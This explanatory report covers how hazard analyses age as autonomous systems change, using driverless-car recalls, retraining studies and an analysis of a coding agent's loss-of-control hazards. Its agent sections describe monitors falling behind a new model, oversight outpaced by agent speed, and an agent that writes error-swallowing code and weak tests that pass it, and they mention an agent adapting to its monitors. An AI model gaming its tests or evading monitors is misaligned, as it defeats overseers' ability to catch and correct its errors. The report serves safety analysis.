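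In April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi met a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It detected the water and slowed down, but drove on into a section it could not cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from driving at the times and places where they were most likely to meet a flooded fast road. The company was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. The restriction made the dangerous situation rarer, but a car that met an unexpected flood would presumably still have slowed without stopping.

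### After retraining

For the drone, Senczyszyn and colleagues went further than setting a limit. They added 3 million time steps of training at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They do not report how the retrained drone performed, and they leave adjusting safety limits during operation to future work. The missing results matter because more training in strong wind could have made the drone worse at something it used to do well, so the new network needs a complete retest, including in still air.

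Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, measured such a loss in a much simpler setting. In the game Frozen Lake, a simulated walker crosses a small grid of ice squares without falling into a hole. The researchers marked every combination of square and move that could lead into a hole, which amounts to a complete context table. They trained a network on one layout, moved the holes, and retrained it on the new layout. Then they tested it on the old layout again:

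| Method of retraining | Safe choices next to a hole | Runs without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% |
| Retraining with a penalty on changes to important weights | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

All three retrained networks mastered the new layout, so a test on the new task alone would have shown no difference between them. After ordinary retraining, the network chose wrongly in about one critical situation in eight, but this made nine runs in ten unsafe because the walker's route passed through the squares where it chose wrongly. In a second game, where the player collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, the share of safe choices fell to 93%, yet every run stayed safe. The share of wrong choices therefore doesn't reliably predict how much harm they do.

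SafeAdapt, the researchers' own method, restricts the network's weights. Before retraining, it calculates a range around each weight such that any network within these ranges provably chooses a safe action in every critical situation of the old layout. After each update, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge. The guarantee requires a finite set of situations and a correct table of unsafe actions, and it covers only the old layout. If the table omits a danger, the network may lose the behaviour that avoided it during retraining.

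In this experiment, retraining did not add to the set of unsafe actions for the old layout. Stepping into a hole had always been unsafe, but the retrained network began to do it. Moving the holes did change the set, because a step that was safe on one grid led into a hole on the other. A real update often combines retraining with a changed environment. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that tasks, environments and robot bodies can change together, which makes it hard to identify what needs adapting.

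Retraining a network can change the meaning of a command. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) discusses robots whose networks express actions on a scale derived from the training data. Suppose 1.0 on this scale means 1 metre per second and a safety rule caps the output at 0.5. If new data include faster movements and 1.0 comes to mean 2 metres per second, the same cap allows 1 metre per second instead of 0.5. The paper also warns that an overall improvement can hide failures in cases that the previous version handled correctly, and it recommends keeping a set of old tests and repeating them after every update or hardware change.

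No STPA study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how a learned controller's hazards change after retraining or a move to a new site. One reason may be that STPA studies have usually left out training. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers and found that in 29 of them the control structure covered only the system in operation. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and counts developers among the controllers. An analyst can then treat "release the retrained network" as a control action and list it as unsafe when nobody has repeated the earlier tests.

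### Three recalls of driverless cars

Recall reports supply some of the real-world evidence that these studies lack. They describe what a car did and which software versions it was running, but they don't include the company's hazard analysis and seldom reveal which parts of the software are learned. They can therefore help establish when a danger began, but not whether an analyst had listed it.

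The oldest of the three cases happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi. According to the *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) filed by Cruise, the taxi's operator, the taxi braked hard but still struck the pedestrian. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision. After stopping, the taxi tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged the person forward. The unsafe action was pulling over, and the context was a pedestrian on the ground in the taxi's path. The misclassified impact belongs among the loss scenarios.

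This context had been missed from the start. The recall covers software dating back to October 2021, and the report mentions no update or new area of operation that caused the problem. Pulling over after a crash is normally a sensible precaution. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur in this way only once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A small test fleet might never drive that far, but Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, and a fleet of that size would reach the estimated distance in 5 to 50 weeks.

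Waymo's school-bus recall followed a software update. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on while its signals were still active. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this behaviour to an interaction between two parts of the software. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and move off to clear the road.

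Driving past the bus was unsafe before and after the release, so a good list of UCAs would have included it from the start. The software change introduced a new cause. But it also made a lower-level action unsafe. The rule "Move off when you are obstructing a priority vehicle" had apparently caused no such violations with the old predictions but led to them with the new ones, although nobody had changed the rule. An analysis of that rule would have become outdated in August 2025.

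By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize staying stopped for the bus, which removed one cause of the UCA but left others. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The UCA was the same as in the autumn, but this time a person supplied the wrong information.

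In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the recorded incidents occurred after Waymo reported the update complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but schools were on holiday for part of that period, and the police do not see every violation.

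The third recall came after Waymo began to offer freeway rides in late 2025, as the news story *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They'll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones* notes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone, or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and resumed it on 25 June with new software.

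While the service was confined to city streets, its vehicles could not enter a freeway construction zone, so a hazard analysis from that time was complete in this respect. That analysis became outdated when the service expanded to freeways. Construction zones are an ordinary part of freeway driving, so an analysis prepared for the freeway service would have been incomplete from the start if it had left them out.

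## How do changes around a language-model agent make its hazard analysis out of date?

Waymo could trace its school-bus recall to a dated software release, but changes around a language-model agent often leave no such record. The agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, with tools for actions such as editing files or running commands. The conditions that made a command safe may stop holding even if the company using the agent redesigns nothing.

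Consider an agent that writes code inside a software company. Each change below can make an ordinary command unsafe.

| What changes | Example | Command that can become unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier puts a new model behind the same interface | An engineer gives the agent a task with the usual instructions |
| Tools | The agent gains access to e-mail | An engineer asks the agent to "let everyone know" about a fault |
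| Permissions | An exception for one task outlives the task | An engineer starts the agent on a different task |
| Volume of work | Agents submit five times as many code changes | A manager assigns one reviewer to each change, as before |
| Users' trust | After months of good results, engineers stop reading the agent's plans | An engineer lets the agent run overnight |
| Reviewers' attention | Reviewers skim because the queue is long | A team releases code on one reviewer's approval |

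Only the first two rows involve new software. The others involve settings, workloads and habits. Release notes do not record these, and few analysts would think to include them as columns in a context table.

### A hazard that consists of a mismatch

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* analyses such an agent at a generic AI company that uses its own most capable model to write code. The three controllers in the control structure are a safety and security team, the company's engineers, and the agent, which controls the codebase. Between them they have seven control actions, such as stopping the agent, changing its permissions and writing code. The researchers list 22 UCAs for these actions. One of the losses they focus on is people losing control of the company's code or infrastructure.

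One of their eight hazards, H-4, is the state in which the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do or how independently it works. The system can enter this state because the model becomes more capable, the safeguards weaken, or both. Like "braking distance" in the warehouse, the wording of H-4 stays valid as conditions change, but it doesn't specify how strong the safeguards have to be today.

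The researchers derive three constraints from H-4. First, the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities. Second, if the model's capabilities exceed them, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work they can cover. Third, if a loss has occurred, the company must halt the model, audit what it did and repair the damage. It may restart the model only after validating the safeguards against the capability the model has shown.

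A mismatch between the model and its safeguards is difficult to detect because a company has to measure both in comparable terms. A high score on a coding test shows that the model has improved, but not whether reviewers can still find its mistakes. Testing the model and safeguards together is more informative. AI companies already run exercises in which an agent tries to damage some code and testers check whether the monitors notice. Each result applies only to the model and monitors tested, so the testers would have to repeat the exercise whenever either changed.

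Somebody also needs the authority to restrict the model. The researchers searched published safety frameworks and regulations to find who is responsible for each control action. They found a named executive who can approve temporary internal use before a full audit, but no named role for pausing or restricting use afterwards. They note that companies may have assigned this job without saying so publicly.

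The list of UCAs also omits the decisions most likely to create H-4, because none of the seven control actions is "switch to a new model" or "change the alert thresholds". STPA could include such an entry, for example "the safety team approves a new model while the monitors still fit the old one". The researchers handle these decisions with a different method, described below.

### An intervention that comes too late

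One UCA linked to H-4 is that the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. Several of the loss scenarios for this UCA can happen without anything breaking. The warning may wait in a queue, or the team may recognise the problem at once but need approval to act. Automated systems may also have picked up the harmful code before the stop command arrives.

The public documents behind the analysis describe human review about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, and agents that work for anywhere from a few minutes to a day. If review begins only after the whole run is over, an error in the first minute could go unseen for about 40 minutes in a ten-minute run and about eight and a half hours in an eight-hour run. Reviewers meet their 30-minute target in both cases, but like the robot's 1.2-metre trigger, the target no longer suits the system after the system changes.

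Some safeguards act sooner. The generic company confines agents to restricted environments, requires human approval for unusual commands, and automatically blocks some risky actions during the most autonomous work. Only actions that get past these controls are left for the later review.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* identifies wrong timing and wrong duration as the types of unsafe control action that could be especially hard to prevent, because people and AI systems can work at such different speeds. A supervisor's rule for when to step in can become inadequate if the agent speeds up. An engineer who checks the work every 20 minutes does so after every 20 actions if the agent takes one action a minute, but after every 200 if a faster version takes ten. To check after every 20 actions again, the engineer would have to look every two minutes,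 which soon becomes impractical.

The more practical remedy is to slow the agent. One constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* requires the system to detect when the agent is outpacing its overseers, and then to throttle it or hold back its output until they catch up. This sacrifices some of the speed that made the agent attractive, so there will likely be pressure to relax the limit.

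The argument about speed is qualitative, and the *STAMP/STPA* paper does not measure how quickly people intervene. The paper covers a simple loop in which people supervise a process that contains an AI, and it leaves out interactions among several agents, management layers above the supervisor, and systems that modify themselves.

Delay can also begin in an organisation long before anyone starts an agent. In 2024, Rismani and colleagues found that some UCAs in their case studies came from poor coordination rather than a malfunction or a bad design decision. For example, developers of an image generator might receive safety requirements that are incomplete or that arrive too close to the launch to act on. They also found that whether an AI system's control action was unsafe often depended on its social and organisational context. A launch date that left a month for safety work can become unsafe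 if the requirements arrive three weeks late, even though the model and the date have not changed.

None of their three cases involved an agent, but agents make coordination harder in at least one way. The person who sets a task, the team that grants permissions and the people who review the result may each assume that someone else has noticed a change.

### Harm without a failed control

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, is a different method from STPA. Analysts using STPA start with commands and identify which could be unsafe, whereas those using FRAM start with everyday work and examine whether its normal variation could cause harm even if every control operates as designed.

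The basic unit in FRAM is a function, an activity such as "review a code change". An analyst describes each function by up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions that must hold before it starts, the resources it uses, the controls that regulate it, and its time limits. Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as the other's input, or as one of its conditions, resources, controls or time limits. For example, the risk score that a monitor outputs is one of the controls on the decision to accept code.

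Every function varies; for example, one careful review takes an hour and another takes ten minutes, and both may be acceptable. The analyst looks for what could happen if several coupled functions vary at the same time, each within its acceptable range. A harmful result that emerges from such a combination is called "resonance".

For the coding agent, the researchers model four everyday functions. A developer sets the task, the agent writes the code, reviewers and automated checks decide whether to accept it, and monitors examine the session. In the background, one function provides the computing infrastructure and another sets policies and permissions. The policy function regulates all four everyday functions, so if it drifts, they can all drift in the same direction. The monitors work after the session, so their score may arrive after the code is accepted.

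STPA can also account for drift. The researchers' own loss scenarios include an engineer who stops checking an agent because it has done well, and a team that grows used to warning signs because earlier ones proved harmless. Each scenario explains a lapse by one controller. FRAM adds the possibility that several lapses share a cause and therefore occur together.

### How safeguards fall behind the agent

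One of the resulting patterns is correlated control drift. The company lets permission exceptions accumulate and removes monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. Its review requirements stay the same while the number of code changes grows, and nobody updates the agent's standing instructions after a model upgrade. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but they all reduce the margin of safety in response to the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster, fatigue with false alarms and growing trust in the agent.

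A calculation with invented figures shows why the correlation matters. Suppose automated checks, monitors and reviewers each miss one serious fault in ten, independently of one another. Together they miss one in 1,000. If each starts to miss two in ten, together they miss eight in 1,000. If the agents also submit three times as many changes with the same share of faults, 24 times as many faults get through. If the three no longer fail independently and all miss the same faults, together they miss 200 in 1,000.

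Under Leveson and Thomas's rule, a safeguard never removes an unsafe control action from the list, so "the agent writes harmful code" was already listed before the safeguards weakened. Weaker safeguards do affect whether policy decisions are safe. For example, granting an exception to the usual permissions might be harmless the first time but unsafe the fiftieth, when the other 49 exceptions are still in force. An analyst who judged each exception separately would not account for the number already granted.

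Replacing the model produces the same mismatch at once. Engineers set the monitors according to how the old model behaves. The company then releases a new model internally, perhaps before it has finished testing it or updated the monitors. The new model makes different mistakes and people give it harder tasks, but the monitors still check for the old mistakes. The system is in state H-4 from the new model's first day, even though nobody has weakened a safeguard.

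"The safety team does not reset the monitors" was harmless until the model was swapped, when it became unsafe. An analyst can foresee this case and add "after a model change" to the entry, but someone still has to test the new model to find the right monitor settings. The new model may be safer than the old one, but the company has no good evidence either way until those tests are done. Badly matched monitors may also raise more false alarms, which would encourage the slower drift.

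The last route is a feedback cycle in which the agent's own code becomes the standard for judging later code. The agent writes a change and an explanation, a developer submits them, and reviewers add the change to the codebase. The agent then reads that codebase as background for its next task. With each cycle, more of the tests, documentation and examples come from the agent, so any systematic bias in its work can enter the tests that should expose it.

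Suppose the agent tends to write code that continues after an error without recording it. It also writes the tests, which check only that the program keeps running. The code passes, and a reviewer approves it. Several months later, most of the neighbouring code does the same, so a reviewer who compares a new change with it sees nothing unusual. The reviewer's instruction is still to approve changes that pass the tests and fit the existing code, but following it no longer provides an independent check. Replacing the model might not help much, because the new model would read the old one's code.

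The matching hazard, H-7, is that the system being evaluated influences the criteria for evaluating it. The constraint is to set and maintain those criteria independently of that system. To do this, engineers might keep a set of tests that no agent has written or edited, though they would have to extend it as the product grew.

A fourth pattern can appear on the first day, before anything changes. Reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code, so they may look for confirmation of what the agent intended instead of judging the code for themselves. A hazard analysis that omitted this pattern would have been incomplete from the start.

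### What the patterns rest on

The researchers have not shown that any of these patterns occurs in practice. They had no operational data from an AI developer, and reconstructed their generic company from public documents, such as safety frameworks and risk reports. This matters particularly for FRAM, which relies on observing how people actually work. Public documents mostly describe how the work is supposed to be done, and are least likely to mention the shortcuts and exceptions that lead to drift.

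A language model also produced about 250 candidate loss scenarios, and a separate instance grouped them into about 30 general types. A model helped find couplings between functions and suggested possible resonance patterns. The researchers reviewed the results, but they warn that this help can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage. They dropped two patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the controls they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Other analysts could have drawn a different control structure from the same documents.

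FRAM fits AI agents imperfectly. It normally assumes that technology varies little compared with people, and the researchers had to set that assumption aside. It also assumes that people and machines perform as well as imperfect conditions allow, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to its monitors.

The causal chains are still plausible, and a company could test them with its own records. It could look for drift by tracking, over time, the number of agent-written changes per reviewer, the age of its permission exceptions, and the time from an alert to an intervention. The case for the model-swap pattern is stronger because it requires only that a company adopt a new model and leave its monitors unchanged, both of which are ordinary.

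### How quickly a year's analysis ages

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks how quickly the models themselves change. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time that a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the horizon grows by a factor of $2^{m/3.6}$ in $m$ months:

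| Time since the last review | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

Suppose a company always uses the newest model and reviews its hazard analysis once a year. Just before each review, it would be relying on safeguards chosen for models with about a tenth of the current model's horizon. A yearly review might be enough for the list of losses and the wording of H-4, but it would be far too slow for the monitor settings and the limits on unsupervised work.

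More frequent reviews would reduce the problem without solving it. Capability inside a company jumps when the company changes models, and the hazard analysis can become out of date that day. A quarterly review could come almost three months later, which is a reason to tie some checks to events, such as a model change, instead of the calendar. A company that kept the same model all year would avoid these jumps, but its permissions, workload and habits could still change.

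The tenfold figure depends on the trend continuing. METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months, which gives a factor of only 3.3 a year. A reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. A 10% change in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the yearly factor between about 8 and 13. The horizons themselves are less certain than their growth rate, because a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them.

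The time horizon measures how long a person would need for a task, so a tenfold increase doesn't mean that an agent runs for ten times as long. Nor does it mean ten times the danger or ten times as many UCAs. A tenfold rise from today's longer horizons may represent a larger change in ability than the early tenfold rises did. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differed little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

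Agents also perform worse on real work than on these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap makes METR's curve less reliable as a forecast of what an agent will do in a particular company. The company's safeguards may still be falling behind, because people may assign longer tasks based on the test results, and reviewers will have more errors to catch if the agent often fails at those tasks.

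The checks may improve more slowly than the agents. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before. A company testing its safeguards against each new model needs such evaluations. People still have to do much of that design work, while the agents produce code faster with each version.

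## What should trigger a new hazard analysis?

A company cannot repeat its whole hazard analysis after every change, and a yearly repeat can leave it with a wrong list of UCAs for months, so it needs a rule for which changes require a new analysis. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, derives that rule from the analysis itself. Every judgment that a command is safe depends on assumptions, for example that a catalyst does not react with ethylbenzene, or that a warehouse runs only 20 robots. If engineers write these assumptions down and keep checking them, they will know when one has failed and which part of the analysis they need to revise.

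In this approach, a leading indicator is a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed or become dangerously weak, and that someone must act to prevent an accident. Checking for these signs can show that a hazard analysis is incomplete or outdated.

The chemical industry had spent decades looking for indicators of risk that would work at any plant, such as maintenance backlogs or the number of small leaks. Leveson thinks this search made little progress because risk depends too much on the particular system. She instead borrows from assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed mainly to help the US Army plan years ahead.

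### Assumptions with limits and expiry dates

Her main technical example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The designers required it to handle up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. They assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on that figure, so somebody had to monitor traffic density and review the assumption when the 20 years were up.

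Other assumptions aren't tied to a date but could fail when a new kind of aircraft enters service. TCAS handles two aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots, because its designers assumed that no airliner would exceed 600 knots. It also depends on every aircraft having a working transponder, a radio device that answers signals from other aircraft and from the ground. TCAS cannot show an aircraft without one. In the earlier notation for the true set of UCAs, each of these assumptions sets a limit on $D_t$, the range of responses that the analysts considered.

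Safeguards add new assumptions. An instruction from TCAS could distract a pilot during take-off, so the designers added a mode that shows nearby traffic without giving instructions. They assumed pilots would use it only during take-off or on the final approach to parallel runways. A pilot who leaves it on for the whole flight loses the instructions that prevent collisions, so the airline has to check how pilots use it.

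### Four ways to handle an assumption

Two of Leveson's four tools are shaping actions and hedging actions. Shaping actions keep an assumption true, as when a drying agent in a tank keeps out the moisture that would corrode it. Hedging actions prepare for the assumption's failure. To find them, the analyst supposes that the assumption has already failed and asks what people could do now to be ready. The two categories overlap, since Leveson counts an evacuation plan as shaping even though it helps only after something has gone wrong.

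A signpost is a future event, such as new construction at a plant, that is identified during design and will require a prepared response. Assumption checking is for changes that nobody planned. While the system operates, the people responsible for risk check whether each assumption still holds.

The assumption for the warehouse robots is that one travelling at 2 metres per second can stop within 1.2 metres.

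| Tool | Purpose | Example for the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping action | Keep the assumption true | Limit the fleet to the size at which engineers tested it |
| Hedging action | Prepare for its failure | Build in a slow mode of 1 metre per second, which needs only 0.43 metres even with the longest delay |
| Signpost | Link a planned change to a response | Before adding robots, measure the delay again and reset the trigger distance |
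| Assumption checking | Find changes that nobody planned | Measure the real stopping distance of several robots every week |

The signpost depends on fleet size, so it would not react to the crowd of fifteen people and eight robots that also lengthened the delay in the warehouse scenarios. The weekly measurement could reveal that problem if somebody took it at a busy time. It could also reveal worn brakes or a slippery floor, even if the analysts had not thought of either.

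### Warnings without a response

The chemical plant in Bhopal, India, stored methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, and relied on a refrigeration unit to keep it cool. The plant was losing money, and its owner, Union Carbide, had ordered cuts. In Leveson's account, the plant switched off the refrigeration, most likely to save money, and raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. The chemical escaped in 1984, causing one of the worst industrial accidents in history.

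The higher threshold removed the early warning of a rising temperature. At the old threshold, the alarm would have kept sounding in the warm tank, and correctly so, because the tank was no longer in the cold state that the designers had assumed. Raising the threshold may have seemed a sensible way to stop the repeated alarms. A request to move an alarm threshold should therefore itself trigger a review, and whoever makes the request should have to show that the hazard analysis supports the new threshold.

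More indicators would not have prevented the Bhopal disaster. An audit two years earlier had found that many safety devices, including alarms and the gas scrubber, were inadequate or did not work, but Union Carbide did not make sure the plant repaired them. A similar accident the year before had killed one person, and the plant continued the same hazardous operation.

In other accidents, an assumption failed and the people who could have acted never learned of it. Years before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, engineers had disproved the assumption that its O-ring seals would fail independently, but nobody recorded this in the database used for the launch decision. Before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, the Swiss control centre had for some time worked at night without the second controller that the safety design assumed. The airline involved had also long failed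 to train its pilots to obey the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, when it contradicted a controller. Apparently, either nobody was responsible for checking the training or whoever was responsible did not check it.

Leveson wants a record for every indicator that states the assumption behind it, how and when somebody will check that assumption, and what they will do if it has failed. A named person or group has to be responsible, preferably one that does not also have to meet the project's deadlines. The company should write the response in advance, because people under pressure tend to explain bad news away.

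She also sets a trigger that needs no threshold. If one of the listed hazards occurs, the company should review its whole safety engineering process, even if nobody was hurt. She reasons that if a robot comes too close to a worker, the analysis, the design or the assumptions about operation must have been wrong. The earlier warnings are still necessary because this trigger comes late, and the next such event may injure someone.

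### Asking whether an assumption can fail

A company that cannot watch everything would normally start with the most likely failures, but Leveson objects that nobody can estimate these likelihoods well for new technology, software or human behaviour. One of her examples is the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787 airliner, which were expected to malfunction once in 10 million flight hours but malfunctioned twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more malfunctions in that time would have been about one in 74,000.

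Accidents draw attention to bad estimates, so a list of such cases cannot show how often estimates are wrong. Studies in which separate teams assessed the same system provide better evidence, and those teams also estimated very different frequencies. People's intuition is also biased toward giving dramatic events a high probability and gradual shifts, such as a slow change in attitudes, a low one.

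Leveson therefore asks whether an assumption is vulnerable, meaning that it could plausibly fail at some time during the system's life. Any vulnerable assumption is a candidate for the programme, however likely it is to fail. An analyst can see that "Reviewers will always read the agent's code carefully" is vulnerable without guessing whether the chance of failure is 5% or 50%.

Leveson accepts that plausibility is a proxy for likelihood, but argues that choosing between two categories leaves less room for error than estimating a figure such as 0.00000035. Her method removes the need for exact probabilities, but somebody must still judge which events are too unlikely to consider. For example, she treats a meteorite hitting an aircraft as impossible for practical purposes, and the only reason to do so is that it is extremely unlikely.

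### Can anyone watch so many assumptions?

The more serious objection is that almost any assumption about people or software could fail within 20 years, and the list could become so long that nobody reads the results. NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia in 2003, and none of them helped predict the loss or showed that the programme was becoming more dangerous.

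Leveson replies that a list derived from a hazard analysis is shorter and more relevant. An early version of her approach, applied to NASA's reorganised safety management after the accident, produced a list of 250 potential risks. Shaping and hedging actions could deal with most of these risks, so most didn't need continual assessment. Where a process enforces many rules at once, occasionally checking that people follow the process can replace checking each rule separately.

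The comparison between 250 and 600 is only a rough guide, because a risk may need several metrics or none. A small test at a drinking-water plant is more informative. Dokas and colleagues used an extension of STPA called EWaSAP, which specifies the data that would reveal each failed assumption and the sensors that could collect them. They identified 43 warning signs, six of which the plant already used. Managers and staff considered 14 of the 43 important enough to add to their safety system. The test shows that the method can find signs operators had missed and that people who know the plant can cut the list to a manageable length, but it does not show that using the 14 signs prevents accidents.

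False alarms limit how many assumptions a company can monitor more than the work of listing them does. Suppose a company checks 250 assumptions every month, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. It will average 2.5 false alarms a month and have at least one in about 92% of months. Staff will soon expect false alarms, so the company should record every vulnerable assumption but attach alarms to only some of them.

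Every assumption on the list is vulnerable, so vulnerability does not help with that choice. Leveson ranks indicators by the severity of the hazard involved. How fast an assumption can fail also matters, and people can often measure this even when they cannot estimate the probability of an accident. A bridge's load limit may stay valid for decades, so an inspector can check it every few years, but the number of code changes per reviewer can double in a few months.

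### One assumption about a coding agent

A hazard analysis of a coding agent might assume that reviewers can read every change the agent proposes. Leveson discusses a similar case at NASA, which set up an independent authority to review technical decisions after the Columbia accident. If its reviews took too long, engineers might start to work around it. Increasing review time would therefore be a leading indicator, and NASA would respond to a significant rise by finding the cause and bringing the time down.

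Suppose ten people review the coding agent's changes. Each can spend four hours a day on reviews, and a careful reading takes 30 minutes, so together they can read 80 changes a day. The agent now submits 50 a day, and that number grows by 10% a month, so it will pass 80 in just under five months.

An alarm at 80 would come too late, because the company needs time to respond. If it takes $L$ months to hire and train more reviewers, the number of changes grows at a monthly rate $g$, and the present reviewers can read $C$ changes a day, the alarm should sound at

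$$T = \frac{C}{(1+g)^L}$$

With two months of training, this gives $80/1.1^2$, or about 66 changes a day, which the agents will reach in roughly three months. If their output grows by 20% a month instead, the threshold falls to about 55, and they will pass it within the first month. The assumed growth rate therefore needs checking too.

This indicator shows only whether the reviewers have enough time. Overloaded reviewers may skim instead of letting the queue grow, and then the company would see no delay. To test how well they read, a safety team could plant 20 known faults a month in the code under review and remove them before release. Suppose careful reviewers find 90% of such faults. If an alarm sounds whenever reviewers find 15 or fewer, careful reviewers would set it off in about 4% of months. If their success rate fell to 70%, the alarm would sound in about 76% of months, so the team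 would probably detect the decline within a month or two.

| | Time to read | Quality of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Changes submitted per day | Planted faults found per month |
| Threshold | 66 or more | 15 or fewer out of 20 |
| Owner | Head of the review team | A safety team with no delivery deadlines |
| Response | Train more reviewers, and hold submissions to 80 a day in the meantime | Lower the daily limit, read recent changes again, and re-examine the UCAs about approving and releasing code |

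A manager could silence the first alarm by deciding that 15 minutes is enough for a careful reading. Capacity would appear to double to 160 changes a day, much as the new alarm setting at Bhopal made a warm tank look normal. The company can guard against this by allowing the shorter time only if reviewers still find the planted faults at that speed.

A new model should prompt the safety team to recheck both indicators. The changes it proposes may be longer or harder to follow, so the team would have to measure the reading time again and plant different faults. Even then, planted faults test only the kinds of mistake the team has thought of, so a reviewer who finds all of them might still miss an error peculiar to the new model.

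### What the law counts as a change

The European Union's AI Act sets three minimum triggers for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants and many AI medical devices. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage the system's risks continuously, repeat a formal assessment after a "substantial modification", and monitor the system after it goes on sale.

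As of December 2026, most of these duties are law but do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the central high-risk rules, including those on risk management, until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, treats the monitoring duty as having applied to AI in some regulated products since August 2026. It is unclear how that could work, because the rules that define which of these systems are high-risk do not apply until 2028.

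In the formal assessment, called a conformity assessment, the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to *Article 43* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment even if only its current user will keep using it. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body.

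A change to an AI system counts as substantial under the AI Act if it meets two conditions, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank analysis in a series with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. The initial assessment must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example.

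If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, so they do not set off this trigger. CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. A broad one covers more later changes, so the provider can avoid repeating the procedure. This is reasonable if the provider has analysed those changes, but a plan to retrain the model every year does not show that next year's model will be safe.

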